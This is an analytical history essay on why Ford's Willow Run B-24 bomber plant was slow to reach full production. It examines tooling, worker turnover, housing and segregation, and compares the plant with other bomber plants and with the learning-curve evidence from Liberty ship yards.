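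The other plant in Truman's announcement is some evidence in Ford's favor, because it was also delayed even though its owner, Curtiss-Wright, was an established aircraft manufacturer. According to Time's *Truman v. a Giant*, the new plant in Columbus, Ohio, was supposed to start making a Navy dive-bomber in December 1941 but began in September 1942. The committee reported that the company had still not made one that the Navy considered usable in combat. The comparison is limited, because the dive-bomber was a new design, while the B-24 was already flying when Ford took it on.

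The strongest evidence against Ford is that other firms also faced design changes but started production sooner. *The Production Record* says that Ford got into production later than most airframe manufacturers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had originally sought. The moving line itself can't have been the mistake, since Kindelberger's own company started one in Dallas in May 1942. Ford differed in setting up a complete assembly-line organization for the B-24 from the beginning, before it had built the aircraft any other way. Unlike established manufacturers, it could not keep producing by older methods while it brought in new ones.

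The two explanations are therefore compatible. The Army and Consolidated determined how many changes there were, and Ford's choice of tooling determined much of the delay each one caused. A plant with softer tools would have lost less time in 1942 and 1943, but it would probably have needed many more workers to match Willow Run's 1944 output, and Ford was already short of them.

By 1944 the plant could start building a new model without slowing down much. It built its first B-24J in April and kept up its March rate of about 17 bombers per working day. The B-24J closely resembled the B-24H, though, so Ford's toolmakers had far less to alter than the summer before.

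## Why could the plant not find and keep enough workers?

Ford built the plant on farmland nearly an hour's drive from Detroit. The area had few people to hire and almost nowhere for newcomers to live, and many of the workers Ford hired soon left. *The Story of Willow Run* (Wilson, 1956), a local history based on Ford's archives and interviews with residents, puts the planned workforce at 50,000 to 100,000, five to ten times the population of Ypsilanti, the nearest city. According to *Chronology*, employment rose from 22,435 in June 1942 to 37,133 in February 1943 and peaked at 42,506 in June 1943. By June 1944 it had dropped to 28,411.

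Several accounts put peak employment at 42,331, probably from a different count made at about the same time. Sherman and Shackman date that number to the end of 1943, but Wilson reports only 35,644 workers in January 1944. Quigley says 17,000 remained by the summer of 1944, but that number fits early 1945 much better, when Wilson reports 16,000. By all of these figures, the workforce was already shrinking when production peaked in March 1944.

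### Turnover

In one month, Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100. The headcount barely moved, but thousands of jobs had changed hands.

Suppose a plant has 40,000 workers, and each month 3,000 leave and are replaced. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 39 percent of the original workers are still there a year later, and at any time about one worker in five has less than three months' experience. If newcomers work at half speed for those three months, the plant loses about a tenth of its output, plus the time experienced workers spend teaching them. The loss is smaller if the turnover is confined to the same 10,000 jobs, though some stations on the line then always have beginners. Ford's monthly employment cards, listed in the Benson Ford Research Center's *Willow Run Labor Bibliography*, might show which pattern was closer to what happened at Willow Run.

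Turnover was also high while the plant was growing. In February 1943, Edsel Ford told Truman's committee that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, 5,000 of them for the armed forces, according to the Northern Advocate. Employment rose by about 14,700 over roughly the same eight months, so the plant must have hired about 25,000 people. Between 40 and 67 percent of the February workforce had therefore been there for less than eight months, depending on whether those who left were mostly recent hires or longer-serving workers. These numbers are approximate, and Edsel Ford put the workforce at only 30,000.

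By his figures, the military took about 600 Willow Run workers a month, including volunteers (5,000 in eight months), which rules out the popular claim that it drafted 8,200 every month. At 8,200 a month, the armed forces would have taken the equivalent of the entire peak workforce in just over five months. The 8,200 may be a total that someone mistook for a monthly rate.

### Distance, pay and management

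According to *Overcoming Fear*, Majerczyk's article on labor at the plant, Edsel Ford had expected the Detroit area to house most of the workforce. Then the government rationed gasoline and tires. Thousands of people kept driving, so Majerczyk overstates the effect in writing that the rationing laws forbade the commute from Detroit. Wilson describes a couple, Margaret and Ferdie Schultz, who drove 49 miles each way from Holly, Michigan, for seventeen months. They worked opposite shifts and for weeks at a time saw each other just long enough to say hello or goodbye. When Margaret was on days, she left at five in the morning and got home after six in the evening.

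Commutes like hers were probably common. In January 1944 nearly 14,000 people lived in the government's housing near the plant. Even if all of them, including the children, had worked there, three-fifths of the workforce would still have lived elsewhere. The government opened access roads in September 1942, but the ribbon-cutting for the expressway to Detroit was not until March 1945, less than four months before production ended.

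Willow Run paid well, so low wages don't explain the shortage of workers. In an unpublished memoir cited by Sherman and Shackman, one woman said she went from 35 cents an hour at a dairy store to $1.10 at the plant. The plant paid unskilled workers so much more than the government did that the nearby dormitories struggled to find cleaners, and a personnel officer suggested hiring anyone with a pulse who could sign their name. But people who lived in Detroit could presumably earn similar wages at the many other war plants there, without the drive to Willow Run.

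Ford's reputation for mistreating its workers may also have put people off. Harry Bennett, who ran the company's security force, the Service Department, had used spies and beatings to keep unions out. Ford signed its first contract with the United Auto Workers (UAW) only in 1941, shortly after breaking ground at Willow Run. The contract gave workers there protections that earlier Ford workers had lacked. According to Majerczyk, a 1942 copy included a grievance procedure and seniority rights, and required Bennett's men to wear identifying clothes so that they could not spy on workers.

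In September 1943, union leaders representing 35,000 Willow Run workers still blamed management, and they wrote to Roosevelt, Truman and the Secretary of War to ask for an investigation. According to Dominion's *Investigation Urged* (1943), a New Zealand newspaper report, they called the plant "one of the outstanding failures of this war." They said that the plant could never recruit enough workers, that its labor policy had slowed production, and that Ford was putting up another large building there with no prospect of staffing it. They also claimed that Ford was sending aircraft elsewhere for final assembly because its own assembly departments couldn't keep up with the parts-makers. That may have been partly true, but the government had planned from the beginning for Ford to ship kits for assembly elsewhere.

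### Housing came late

By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles of the plant, according to Sherman and Shackman. Some landlords rented one room to two people, who slept there at different times of day. Other workers lived in tents, trailers, shacks and cars. In late August 1942, two weeks before the first bomber was finished, state police evicted workers who had been camping near the plant in crowded, unsanitary conditions.

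That May, federal officials had announced plans for Bomber City, a permanent community of 6,000 homes. Conservatives in Superior Township, one of the proposed sites, opposed it because they feared that 40,000 union members would form a progressive voting bloc. According to Tropics of Meta's *The Motor City at War* (2013), a review of Sarah Jo Peterson's book on Willow Run, business leaders saw permanent public housing as a threat to the private market, and the military thought it would divert resources from weapons. Henry Ford also resisted building homes for the workers. In August the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, cut the plan to 2,500 homes, and in October officials switched to temporary buildings at the UAW's request.

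The argument lasted five months, and the first dormitory opened about four months after it ended. The table shows how late the housing came compared with the workforce and output. The figure for March 1944 is an estimate based on the counts for January and June.

| Month | Workers | Bombers that month | Federal housing near the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 22,435 | 0 | None |
| February 1943 | 37,133 | 70 | First dormitory |
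| June 1943 | 42,506 | 190 | Dormitories for 3,000 people, trailers, perhaps the first apartments |
| March 1944 | about 33,000 | 453 | Room for more than 15,000 people |

Wilson dates the first family apartments to June 1943, while *Chronology* has August. By either date, Ford's workforce was already near its peak, so the housing can't have done much to help Ford reach it, though it may have helped Ford keep workers afterwards. The apartments also didn't fill up. Willow Village, the main group, had apartments for 2,500 families, but its wartime population peaked at 1,728 families in December 1943.

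Workers who lived close to the plant did not always sleep well either. In 1942 two University of Michigan sociologists, Lowell Carr and James Stermer, began studying how the plant was changing the area. According to *36 Willow Run published* (2010), a post on a Stermer family blog, both men took jobs on the production line and took turns living in the dormitories. The walls were thin and people used the hallways around the clock, so it was hard to sleep on any shift. Their students interviewed other workers and residents. In *Willow Run*, the 1952 book based on the project, Carr and Stermer argue that neither manufacturers nor officials had any rule for deciding in advance who should pay for the housing and services that a new factory would need. The blog also gives the district's growth as 2,490 residents to 42,331, but the second number is almost certainly the plant's workforce, most of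 whom lived elsewhere.

Poor living conditions probably kept people off work as well. Majerczyk blames the plant's high absenteeism on the shortage of housing and public services. Even residents of the new housing had to use coal stoves and wait for ice deliveries, and people in the trailers could queue for hours to use a washing machine. These chores were hard to fit around nine-hour shifts, six days a week, especially when both members of a couple worked at the plant.

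### Who could live there

Black workers were excluded from the first public housing. When Willow Lodge, the first group of dormitories, opened in February 1943, the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, pressed for integration. Federal officials instead followed the "community pattern", which in practice meant the Detroit Housing Commission's policy of segregation. According to Tropics of Meta, union allies argued that integration was a matter of democratic principle, though Peterson thinks they might have had more success arguing that it would help war production. By June the government had opened separate housing for Black workers in Inkster and Ypsilanti, including the 80-unit Parkridge Homes.

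Willow Village did not accept its first Black tenants until July 1944. If the apartment and occupancy figures are right, it had more than 700 empty apartments even at its fullest, in a winter when many Black employees presumably had long commutes. There are no figures for how many people quit or never applied because of segregation. Some workers may also have faced discrimination in hiring or on the job. In April 1942, the Ypsilanti NAACP wrote to Edsel Ford to ask for an investigation of reports of discrimination at the plant.

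Ford recruited widely. Bennett sent recruiters to the South with bus passes, and Wilson says workers came from all 48 states. Some white southerners objected to working beside Black colleagues. Ford officials often looked down on the southerners, and so did Josephine Gomon, the director of women workers, though she pushed for racial integration.

### Training and the hiring of women

Ford was already training new hires in classrooms at the plant in 1942, when it had produced very few bombers. According to The Henry Ford, workers heard lectures on the aircraft industry, the B-24 and what would happen if the Allies lost, and specialists such as riveters learned their trade there. The claim that up to 8,000 students a week finished the course and reported for work can't be true of a normal week, because at that rate the school would have replaced the entire peak workforce in less than six weeks.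 Eight thousand might be the number enrolled at one time.

The small jobs on Ford's line suited recruits who had never worked in a factory. One trained beautician became a carpenter at Willow Run and hammered lids onto boxes of spare parts.

Henry Ford initially refused to hire women, but by May 1942 they made up 15 percent of the workforce and earned the same wages as men in the same jobs, according to Quigley. At the plant's peak, more than 15,000 women worked there, about 35 percent of the workforce. If their share was still 15 percent in June 1942, the plant had about 3,400 women then, and women made up nearly three-fifths of the increase in employment over the following year. Hiring women therefore did more than the new housing to bring the plant to its peak workforce.

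### Moving the work to the workers

The other option was to move some of the work, and on 5 April 1943 Ford agreed to transfer some B-24 production to other sites and subcontract with other manufacturers. This let people make parts and subassemblies where they already lived, while Willow Run concentrated on final assembly. It also partly reversed an earlier decision. According to Quigley, the initial idea had been to make parts at Ford's Rouge complex in Dearborn and assemble them at Willow Run, but General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, worried that parts would be damaged on the way.

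Almost 1,000 Ford factories and independent suppliers made parts or subassemblies for the B-24, but that number doesn't measure how much work left Willow Run. From June 1943 to March 1944, the plant's monthly output rose from 190 bombers to 453 while employment fell by more than a fifth, so output per worker roughly tripled. For decentralization to explain all of that, Ford would have had to move about two-thirds of the work on each bomber elsewhere. Moving a quarter of the work would have raised output per worker by only a third.

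The timing is consistent with decentralization helping, but doesn't prove it. Ford would have needed months to move tools and train workers at other sites, and output of complete bombers didn't rise steeply until the winter. By then the plant also had a new manager and better tools, and the bomber's design was more settled.

### How much of the delay was due to labor?

The plant was short of workers, but that can't have been the main reason for its low output in early 1943. In February 1943 it had 87 percent of its peak workforce and produced about 15 percent of its peak monthly output. By March 1944, each worker was producing about seven times as many bombers. Even if every worker in February 1943 had been a beginner working at half speed, training them all would only have doubled output. Some of them were presumably making parts for later aircraft, so the comparison understates their productivity,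 but most of the sevenfold rise must have had another cause.

At June 1943 output per worker, Ford would have needed about 101,000 people to build 453 bombers a month, almost exactly the number Sorensen had estimated in his hotel room. Housing them would have been practically impossible. Ford managed with about a third as many once the tools worked and some of the production had moved.

Labor and tooling problems also made each other worse. Workers can't get faster at a job when the fixture is missing or out of date, and idle workers probably had less reason to put up with the commute. In 1942, missing tools were probably the bigger problem, since the plant already had more than 22,000 employees three months before it finished its first bomber. By the summer of 1943, the shortage of experienced workers may have mattered more, especially in final assembly. The plant had more people than ever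 but was still finishing fewer than 100 complete bombers a month.

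## Was Willow Run slower than the other bomber plants?

Willow Run started later than the aircraft makers' main plants but reached a much higher production rate than any of them. Ford needed more labor per bomber than its rivals until sometime between the end of 1943 and the spring of 1944.

### First aircraft and peak rates

Consolidated won the contract for a prototype B-24 in March 1939 and flew it that December, so its San Diego plant had a working line well before Ford broke ground. Like Willow Run, Consolidated's new plant at Fort Worth and Douglas's at Tulsa came out of the bomber program of autumn 1940. North American added the B-24 to its existing plant in Dallas. Boeing built the B-17 in Seattle. Douglas built it under license in Long Beach, California, and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, did the same in Burbank.

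*Second Source Manufacturing*, a talk by the Lockheed Martin cost analyst Johnstone (2022), compared these plants using direct labor hours per pound of airframe. The airframe is the aircraft without its engines, guns and other equipment that the government supplied. The data come from the Air Materiel Command's *Source Book of World War II Basic Data* (1952), which compiles manufacturers' monthly reports to the Army.

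| Plant | First aircraft | Aircraft built | Hours per pound, first batch on record | Hours per pound, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego (B-24) | early 1940 | 6,435 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Fort Worth (B-24) | April 1942 | 4,105 | 2.59 | 0.52 |
| Willow Run (B-24) | September 1942 | 8,233 | 21.25 | 0.16 |
| Tulsa (B-24) | April 1943 | 1,052 | 9.91 | 0.54 |
| Dallas (B-24) | July 1943 | 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.64 |
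| Seattle (B-17) | 1938 | 6,981 | 5.79 | 0.63 |
| Long Beach (B-17) | October 1942 | 3,000 | 6.12 | 0.51 |
| Burbank (B-17) | January 1943 | 2,750 | 2.24 | 0.52 |

Ford's 8,233 must include most of its kits, since the Army accepted only 6,792 complete bombers from Willow Run. Some of the dates are probably too late. Tulsa's crews seem to have assembled a few of Ford's kits in 1942, and the Burbank hours transcribed in the online appendix to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) begin in June 1942.

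Fort Worth, a new plant run by the B-24's own designer, had a five-month lead on Willow Run but was not ahead in bombers by the end of 1942. That year the Army accepted 24 complete B-24s from Ford and 17 from plants other than San Diego and Willow Run. Fort Worth also built a transport version, the C-87, which the Army may have counted separately.

Boeing's Seattle plant is the best-documented rival. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the War Department sent Boeing a letter of intent for 512 B-17Es in July 1940. The B-17E was the first version Boeing built in large numbers, and the company delivered the first five in September 1941. The table counts months from each company's letter of intent. Ford's rates are for complete bombers, and the months in which it reached 100 and 200 are estimates.

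| | Boeing, Seattle | Ford, Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | July 1940 | February 1941 |
| First bomber | 14 months | 18½ months |
| 100 a month | 24 months | about 30 months |
| 200 a month | 34 months | about 35 months |
| Peak month | 44 months (362 bombers) | 37 months (453 bombers) |

Ford was behind Boeing for the first two and a half years, then overtook it. Boeing had large advantages, since it had already built 134 earlier B-17s and was expanding a plant that dated from 1935. But its first order was for only 512 aircraft, so its early pace may partly reflect how few the Army had asked for.

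The B-24 plants that Consolidated, Douglas and North American ran never came close to Ford's peak. Going by Johnstone's running totals, San Diego built about 100 bombers a month in the middle of 1942 and about 155 a month in the spring of 1943. It averaged about 200 a month in 1944, when Fort Worth, Tulsa and Dallas averaged about 260 combined. Norris, Sheppard and Warwick, in *Industry may never see World War II production rates again*, credit Seattle with 17 bombers a day at its peak, which would have matched Willow Run. But Seattle's 362 bombers in a month of 27 working days come to about 13 a day, so 17 may have been its output on a single good day.

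### When Ford caught up in hours

Johnstone measures how much of the lead plant's experience each new plant inherited. By September 1942 San Diego had built 680 B-24s. On the learning curve he fitted to its records, its hours per pound had fallen from about 20 for the first aircraft to about 1.9. A new plant would have started at 1.9 if it had inherited all of that experience and at 20 if it had inherited none. Ford started at 21, so Johnstone puts its "learning loss" at 106 percent. The loss was 54 percent at Dallas, 47 percent at Tulsa, 12 percent at Long Beach, 3 percent at Fort Worth and 2 percent at Burbank.

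*Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone 2023), the longer published version, attributes most of the differences to how well the companies cooperated. Consolidated sent managers and engineers from San Diego to run Fort Worth. In May 1941 the three B-17 makers and the government set up a joint committee, which coordinated drawings, schedules and purchases. If Douglas or Vega found a simpler way to make a part, the committee recommended it to all three. The B-24 makers had no such committee. Ford rejected Consolidated's methods and made 21,000 jigs and fixtures of its own, but eventually used only 11,000 of them.

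Ford also caused some of the loss at Dallas. North American worked from Ford's drawings, which were inadequate, and Ford was slow to pass on design changes. North American eventually redrew all the drawings.

Ford's monthly hours have to be estimated from Johnstone's fitted curve for Willow Run:

hours per pound for the nth aircraft = 22.95 × n^(−0.488)

San Diego's hours per pound fell from 0.88 in May 1943 to 0.65 that November, according to figures quoted by Lafond and colleagues. Ford's curve reaches 0.65 at about the 1,500th aircraft. Ford had finished 1,000 complete bombers by 3 November and had sent out at least 311 kits, so it probably passed 1,500 around the end of 1943. The curve reaches 0.47, San Diego's best figure, at about the 2,900th aircraft, which Ford had built by the spring of 1944.

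These dates are probably a little early. The curve runs through the middle of all of Ford's records, and the lowest figure, 0.16, is far below it. If Ford's last bombers took fewer hours than the curve predicts, some earlier ones must have taken more.

A rough check by headcount also suggests the later date. Norris and colleagues put the workforce behind Seattle's peak at 34,000. Willow Run had about 33,000 workers in March 1944, when both plants peaked, and produced about 30 percent more bombers per worker. But the B-17 seems to have needed more labor than the B-24. According to *The Production Record*, a B-17 took 18,600 hours at Seattle in January 1944, 28 percent more than the 14,500 hours for a B-24 at San Diego. That accounts for nearly all of Ford's lead in bombers per worker. Both companies also subcontracted work, and Boeing was subcontracting more than 40 percent of its B-17 work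 in 1943. By this test, Ford was about level with the established plants in March 1944 and pulled clearly ahead only afterwards, if at all.

The figure of 0.16 hours per pound is hard to believe. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives Willow Run's 1944 output as 92 million pounds of airframe, or about 23,000 pounds for each complete bomber. At that rate, a bomber would take about 3,700 hours. In early 1945 the plant had about 16,000 workers on two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, and was finishing roughly 250 bombers a month, which is about 15,000 hours of work per bomber. For the 0.16 figure to be right, three-quarters of those hours would have to be overhead, tool work or spare parts.

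The number may leave out work that Ford had moved elsewhere, or it may be a misprint. Lafond and colleagues found illegible and switched digits in the same source, including a 0.07 for San Diego in August 1943 that they changed to 0.77. Ford's fitted curve ends at about 0.28, still well below San Diego's best. Ford probably ended the war with the lowest hours of any B-24 plant, but by much less than the table shows.

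According to Sinclair (2021), in *WWII Weapons cost, mostly aircraft*, a Usenet post that transcribes official figures, Ford's bombers took fewer man-hours to build but cost about the same, partly because the design changed so often. He lists authorized spending on plant of $94.9 million at Willow Run, $58.7 million at Fort Worth and $39.8 million for the B-24 at San Diego.

### Unequal starting points

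Comparing first batches by hours per pound exaggerates how badly Ford did against San Diego, because San Diego's records begin when its line was already running well. That is why its first batch took only 1.93 hours per pound. New versions were also difficult for experienced companies. Boeing's first five B-17Es took an average of 142,837 direct labor hours each, although its workers had built earlier B-17s for years. At 23,000 pounds per airframe, Ford's first batch took about 490,000 hours per bomber, more than three times as many, but Ford was starting with a new plant, new tools and workers who had mostly never built an aircraft.

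Tulsa built bombers from Ford's kits and could not assemble parts that Ford had not yet shipped, so some of its slowness came from Willow Run. Labor hours are harder to assign to either plant, because each plant's hours per pound depend on how the Army's accountants divided the work and the weight of a kit bomber between Ford and Tulsa.

### Were Ford's bombers badly made?

The best-known complaint about the B-24 is General Henry Arnold's reported remark that crews preferred the B-17. Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, was talking about all B-24s, not just Ford's. The B-24 was faster and had a longer range, but it couldn't fly as high, was harder to handle with a full load, and had a reputation for surviving damage less well. Some pilots preferred it anyway. Army statisticians found that the B-24s of the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, had lower casualties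 than its B-17s, but only because commanders gave them shorter and safer missions. Those figures don't distinguish Ford's bombers from the ones built in San Diego or Texas.

Most of the documented faults were inside the plant. Ford's drawings were so poor that North American replaced them, and Ford scrapped nearly half of its jigs and fixtures, but neither fact is evidence that crews received bad bombers. The Army's use of most B-24Es for training isn't evidence of poor workmanship either, because the design was outdated no matter who built it.

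Ford's methods should, if anything, have made its bombers more alike than other companies'. General Aviation News describes B-17 fairings, the panels that smooth the joint between wing and fuselage, that left the factory undrilled so that workers could fit them to a particular aircraft by hand. The Army accepted Ford's bombers, so they eventually passed its checks, but that doesn't show how much rework they needed first. The claim that Ford's bombers were worse in combat is a rumor without a comparison of losses and mechanical failures for the same model from different plants, flown by the same units on the same missions.

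### Would more plants of the older kind have delivered more by the end of 1943?

Long Beach is probably the best guide to what another plant of the older kind could have done in place of Willow Run. Douglas, an established aircraft maker, opened it during the wartime expansion, and it produced its first B-17 a month after Ford's first B-24. It built 3,000 B-17s in 34 months, an average of 88 a month. If it had run at that rate from the start, it would have built about 1,320 by the end of 1943, when the Army had accepted 1,315 complete bombers from Willow Run. But Long Beach presumably started more slowly than its average, and Ford had also shipped several hundred kits, so a plant like Long Beach would probably have delivered fewer bombers than Willow Run did.

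But Long Beach was much cheaper. Sinclair lists the plant there at $29.6 million, and it was also used for two other types of aircraft, so Willow Run's $94.9 million would have paid for three such plants. At three-quarters of Long Beach's average rate, three plants would have delivered about 3,000 bombers by the end of 1943. They would have needed more workers in total, but could have hired them in three cities. They would not have needed many more hours per bomber. On Johnstone's fitted curves, the first 1,300 aircraft averaged about 1.4 hours per pound at Long Beach and 1.3 at Willow Run, so Ford's tooling had saved very little labor by then.

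The price comparison makes Long Beach look somewhat better than it should, because Douglas subcontracted 40 percent of its output in 1944, so some of the machines were in other companies' factories. A more serious objection is that there may not have been enough people to run the extra plants. According to a study cited by the official historians, the time aircraft makers needed to expand their management was one of the main limits on wartime growth. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 at the end of 1943. Fort Worth started with little learning loss because San Diego sent it some of its managers and engineers, but San Diego could not have done that for many plants at once. Ford brought its own managers and toolmakers, although it too needed the aircraft industry's help.

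Two or three more plants like Long Beach would probably have delivered more bombers by the end of 1943 than Willow Run did, if Douglas or Consolidated could have found people to run them. Ford's method reached a higher peak output, but it did so late. By March 1944, according to Johnstone, Willow Run was already making more bombers than the Army could absorb in the field.

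## How fast did the Liberty ship yards speed up, and why?

American shipbuilders got new yards into production faster than Ford did Willow Run, and the largest yards cut the labor in each ship by half or more. The California Shipbuilding Corporation started building its Los Angeles yard three months before Ford broke ground and delivered its first ship in February 1942, more than six months before Ford's first bomber. Its last ship of the same type, in May 1944, took 73 percent fewer labor hours than the first. Economists long treated results like these as the clearest evidence that workers speed up through experience. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked this against records in the National Archives and found that the yard had also added a great deal of new equipment over the same period, and that the ships built with the least labor were the most likely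 to crack.

### A plain ship from new yards

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo vessel that could carry about 10,000 tons. American yards built about 2,700 of them. Thompson counts 2,580 of the standard type and 119 variants, such as tankers, while the Oregon Encyclopedia's *S.S. Star of Oregon* gives a total of 2,751.

The Liberty ship's design was British. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Pacific Coast Wartime Shipbuilding* (1944), the British government ordered 60 simplified cargo ships from two new American yards in autumn 1940, because German submarines were sinking its merchant fleet. On 3 January 1941 Roosevelt announced 200 similar ships for an American program. Existing yards were full, so the Maritime Commission, the agency that ordered merchant ships, set aside $36 million to build seven new ones and had private companies run them. That was well under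 half of what the government eventually authorized for Willow Run. Later orders raised the number of yards to 16.

The Commission accepted a slow design so that it could get many ships. Turbine makers were busy with Navy orders, so the Commission used an old type of steam engine that other manufacturers could make. A Liberty cruised at 10 or 11 knots, compared with 14 to 19 for the Commission's better ships.

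Most of the people who built Liberty ships were new to the work. Pacific Coast yards built no large ocean-going merchant ships in the fifteen years to 1938. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1945 report *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, shipyard employment on that coast, including naval and repair yards, rose from 18,400 in January 1940 to 592,900 in July 1943. Around Portland, Oregon, it rose from 19,300 to 115,800 in the fifteen months after December 1941. The Portland yards were in or next to a city, whereas Ford had to bring most of its Willow Run workers out to farmland.

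### From bare ground to the first ship

The first Liberty ship took just under a year from Roosevelt's announcement to delivery. MaritimeQuest's *Patrick Henry* (2008) dates the ship's keel-laying, when workers placed the first bottom plates on the building berth, to 30 April 1941 and its delivery to 30 December. The Maritime Administration also lists the *Patrick Henry*, built in Baltimore, as the first Liberty delivered, though the Oregon Encyclopedia claims the *Star of Oregon* entered service first.

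Calship took 13½ months from the start of yard construction to its first delivery, compared with 17 months at Willow Run. It had laid about 50 keels by mid-June 1942 and about 180 by the spring of 1943, or 12 a month between those dates. That was close to the yard's average over its whole Liberty program, so Calship was at full pace within about two years of starting construction. Ford took nearly three years at Willow Run. In August 1942 Howard Vickery, the Maritime Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that it took about a year to build a yard "and get really producing," which was slightly optimistic for Calship.

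The yards were faster than Willow Run partly because they could start building ships before the yards themselves were finished. Calship laid its first keel four and a half months after construction of the yard began. In January 1942 the yard at South Portland, Maine, had only three of its seven planned cranes working, but it had four ships under construction, two of them welded largely by hand. Ships built this way took a lot of labor. Calship delivered its first after 1.7 million hours of work. Ford's assembly line could not start up gradually in this way.

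Shipyard equipment was also more flexible. A crane or welding machine can be used on any part of a ship, and a welder can probably work with a plate that is slightly the wrong size, so the yards needed far less tooling made for a single part.

### Days and hours per ship

Thompson's figures for the first and last Liberties at the four largest yards show how much faster the work became.

| Yard | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Days from keel to delivery, first | Days, last |
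|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon, Portland | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Calship built at least one earlier ship faster than its last. That ship, delivered in June 1943, took 406,000 labor hours and 31 days. West Coast yards in the First World War averaged 309 days on slightly smaller ships, according to Time.

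The Bureau of Labor Statistics averaged the labor hours per ship across 16 yards, in groups of ten ships. The first ten ships from each yard averaged 1,310,000 hours and the thirtieth ten (ships 291 to 300) averaged 384,000, a fall of 71 percent. This overstates the improvement, because only four yards built 300 ships and those four were more efficient than average from the beginning. Their first ten ships averaged about 1,043,000 hours, so their hours fell 63 percent.

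The *Robert E. Peary* is the best-known Liberty ship, but its build time is a poor guide to normal production. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, workers at Richmond launched it 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes after laying the keel and delivered it three days later. Thompson calls it a publicity stunt, and the yard's next-fastest ship took 25 days. Shipyards had staged similar stunts before. Macmillan's *Shipyards in Wartime* credits workers in Portland with building the *Joseph N. Teal* in ten days in 1942, though that figure probably counts only the time to launch.

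Even the ordinary build times leave out work done before the keel was laid. Naval Gazing estimates that a typical Liberty took about 85 days to build, including 35 spent making sections before the keel-laying. A yard could shorten the time from keel-laying to delivery by doing more work beforehand, so labor hours per ship are a better measure of efficiency.

### Welding, prefabrication and one design

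Shipbuilders had traditionally put most of a ship together on the berth, piece by piece. The Liberty yards built large sections elsewhere and used cranes to lift them into place. Naval Gazing estimates that workers assembled about 80 percent of a ship's steel before laying the keel. This let more people work on a ship at once, in better conditions, and turn each plate to the easiest angle for welding. One plant at Richmond employed more than 5,000 people just to make sections for two neighboring yards.

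Prefabrication increased output mainly because the number of berths limited how many ships a yard could build:

ships per month = number of berths × 30 ÷ days each ship spends on the berth

The Oregon yard had 11 berths. Its first ship spent 131 days on a berth, and at that pace the yard would have launched between two and three ships a month. By mid-1943 a ship spent about 17 days on a berth, which allows about 19 launches a month from the same 11 berths. Launching ships more often required more workers, steel and cranes, but not another yard.

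Welding made the large sections practical. A riveted joint needs overlapping plates with holes that line up, so workers had to punch, drill and ream thousands of holes. Welders needed no helpers and learned their trade much faster than riveters did. A Liberty had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding made up about a third of the direct labor.

The third advantage was that the design hardly changed. Suppliers could make tools that were worth making only for hundreds of identical parts, and workers could repeat a few tasks. When the Commission did want changes, yards often finished the ship as planned and sent it straight to a repair yard, where workers replaced items such as doors. The Army's modification centers handled changes to bombers the same way, but the ship changes were far smaller than a new bomber nose.

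Labor hours rose when a yard switched designs. Calship's hours per ship became erratic in mid-1943, when it built 30 tankers among its ordinary Liberties. The Victory ship was a faster and more complicated successor to the Liberty. The first 74 ships of one Victory cargo version averaged 850,000 hours each, about twice what an experienced yard needed for a Liberty. Some of the extra hours went into building a better ship, so the figures don't show how many came from the interruption.

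The labor needed to build the same design also varied widely from yard to yard. Pacific Coast yards averaged 434,100 hours per Liberty in 1943, compared with a national average of 565,800. The Bureau of Labor Statistics named experience as one of the main reasons for such differences, but it also noted that the best yards had large sites, shops close to the berths and cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20. It did not try to measure how much each factor mattered.

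### The case for learning

In 1945 Allen Searle estimated that labor hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled its cumulative output. The Bureau's table fits that range. At the four largest yards, average hours per ship fell from 686,000 for the fifth group of ten ships to 384,000 for the thirtieth, or about 19 percent per doubling.

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from that of workforce and equipment, with data from fifteen yards. In simplified notation, he assumed that

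monthly output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here W is the number of berths, which stands in for all equipment, L is hours worked, and Y is the tons the yard has delivered so far. The term e^(λt) allows for steady technical progress, and A is a constant. The exponent γ measures learning. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, which means doubling a yard's cumulative output raised its monthly output by about 17 percent with the same berths and hours. Calendar time had no significant effect, which suggested that general technical progress didn't explain the gains.

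Rapping urged "extreme caution" in interpreting his results, but later economists mostly ignored the warning. In 1993 Robert Lucas called the Liberty ship data the best evidence he knew of on productivity growth on the job. He praised the "cleanness of the experiment," in which dozens of crews had built the same ship in the same period with apparently fixed facilities.

Thompson argues that the experiment was much less clean than this, because the number of berths is a poor guide to a yard's equipment, methods changed abruptly instead of improving steadily, and the quality of the ships did not stay the same.

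### What the money bought at Calship

Thompson's data on Calship cover the labor hours, dates and hull fractures of individual ships, the yard's monthly employment, and the investments the Commission approved. He found that the initial approvals, $9.1 million for 14 berths and their supporting facilities, were a third of the total investment. In January 1942 the Commission added $2.8 million for more prefabrication space and automatic welding. That June it added $1.9 million, mainly for larger cranes, and other approvals up to January 1943 came to $8.2 million. Another $4.7 million in April 1943 mostly prepared the yard for Victory ships. Rapping's measure would miss nearly all of this *capital deepening*, an increase in the plant and equipment available to each worker, because it counted only berths.

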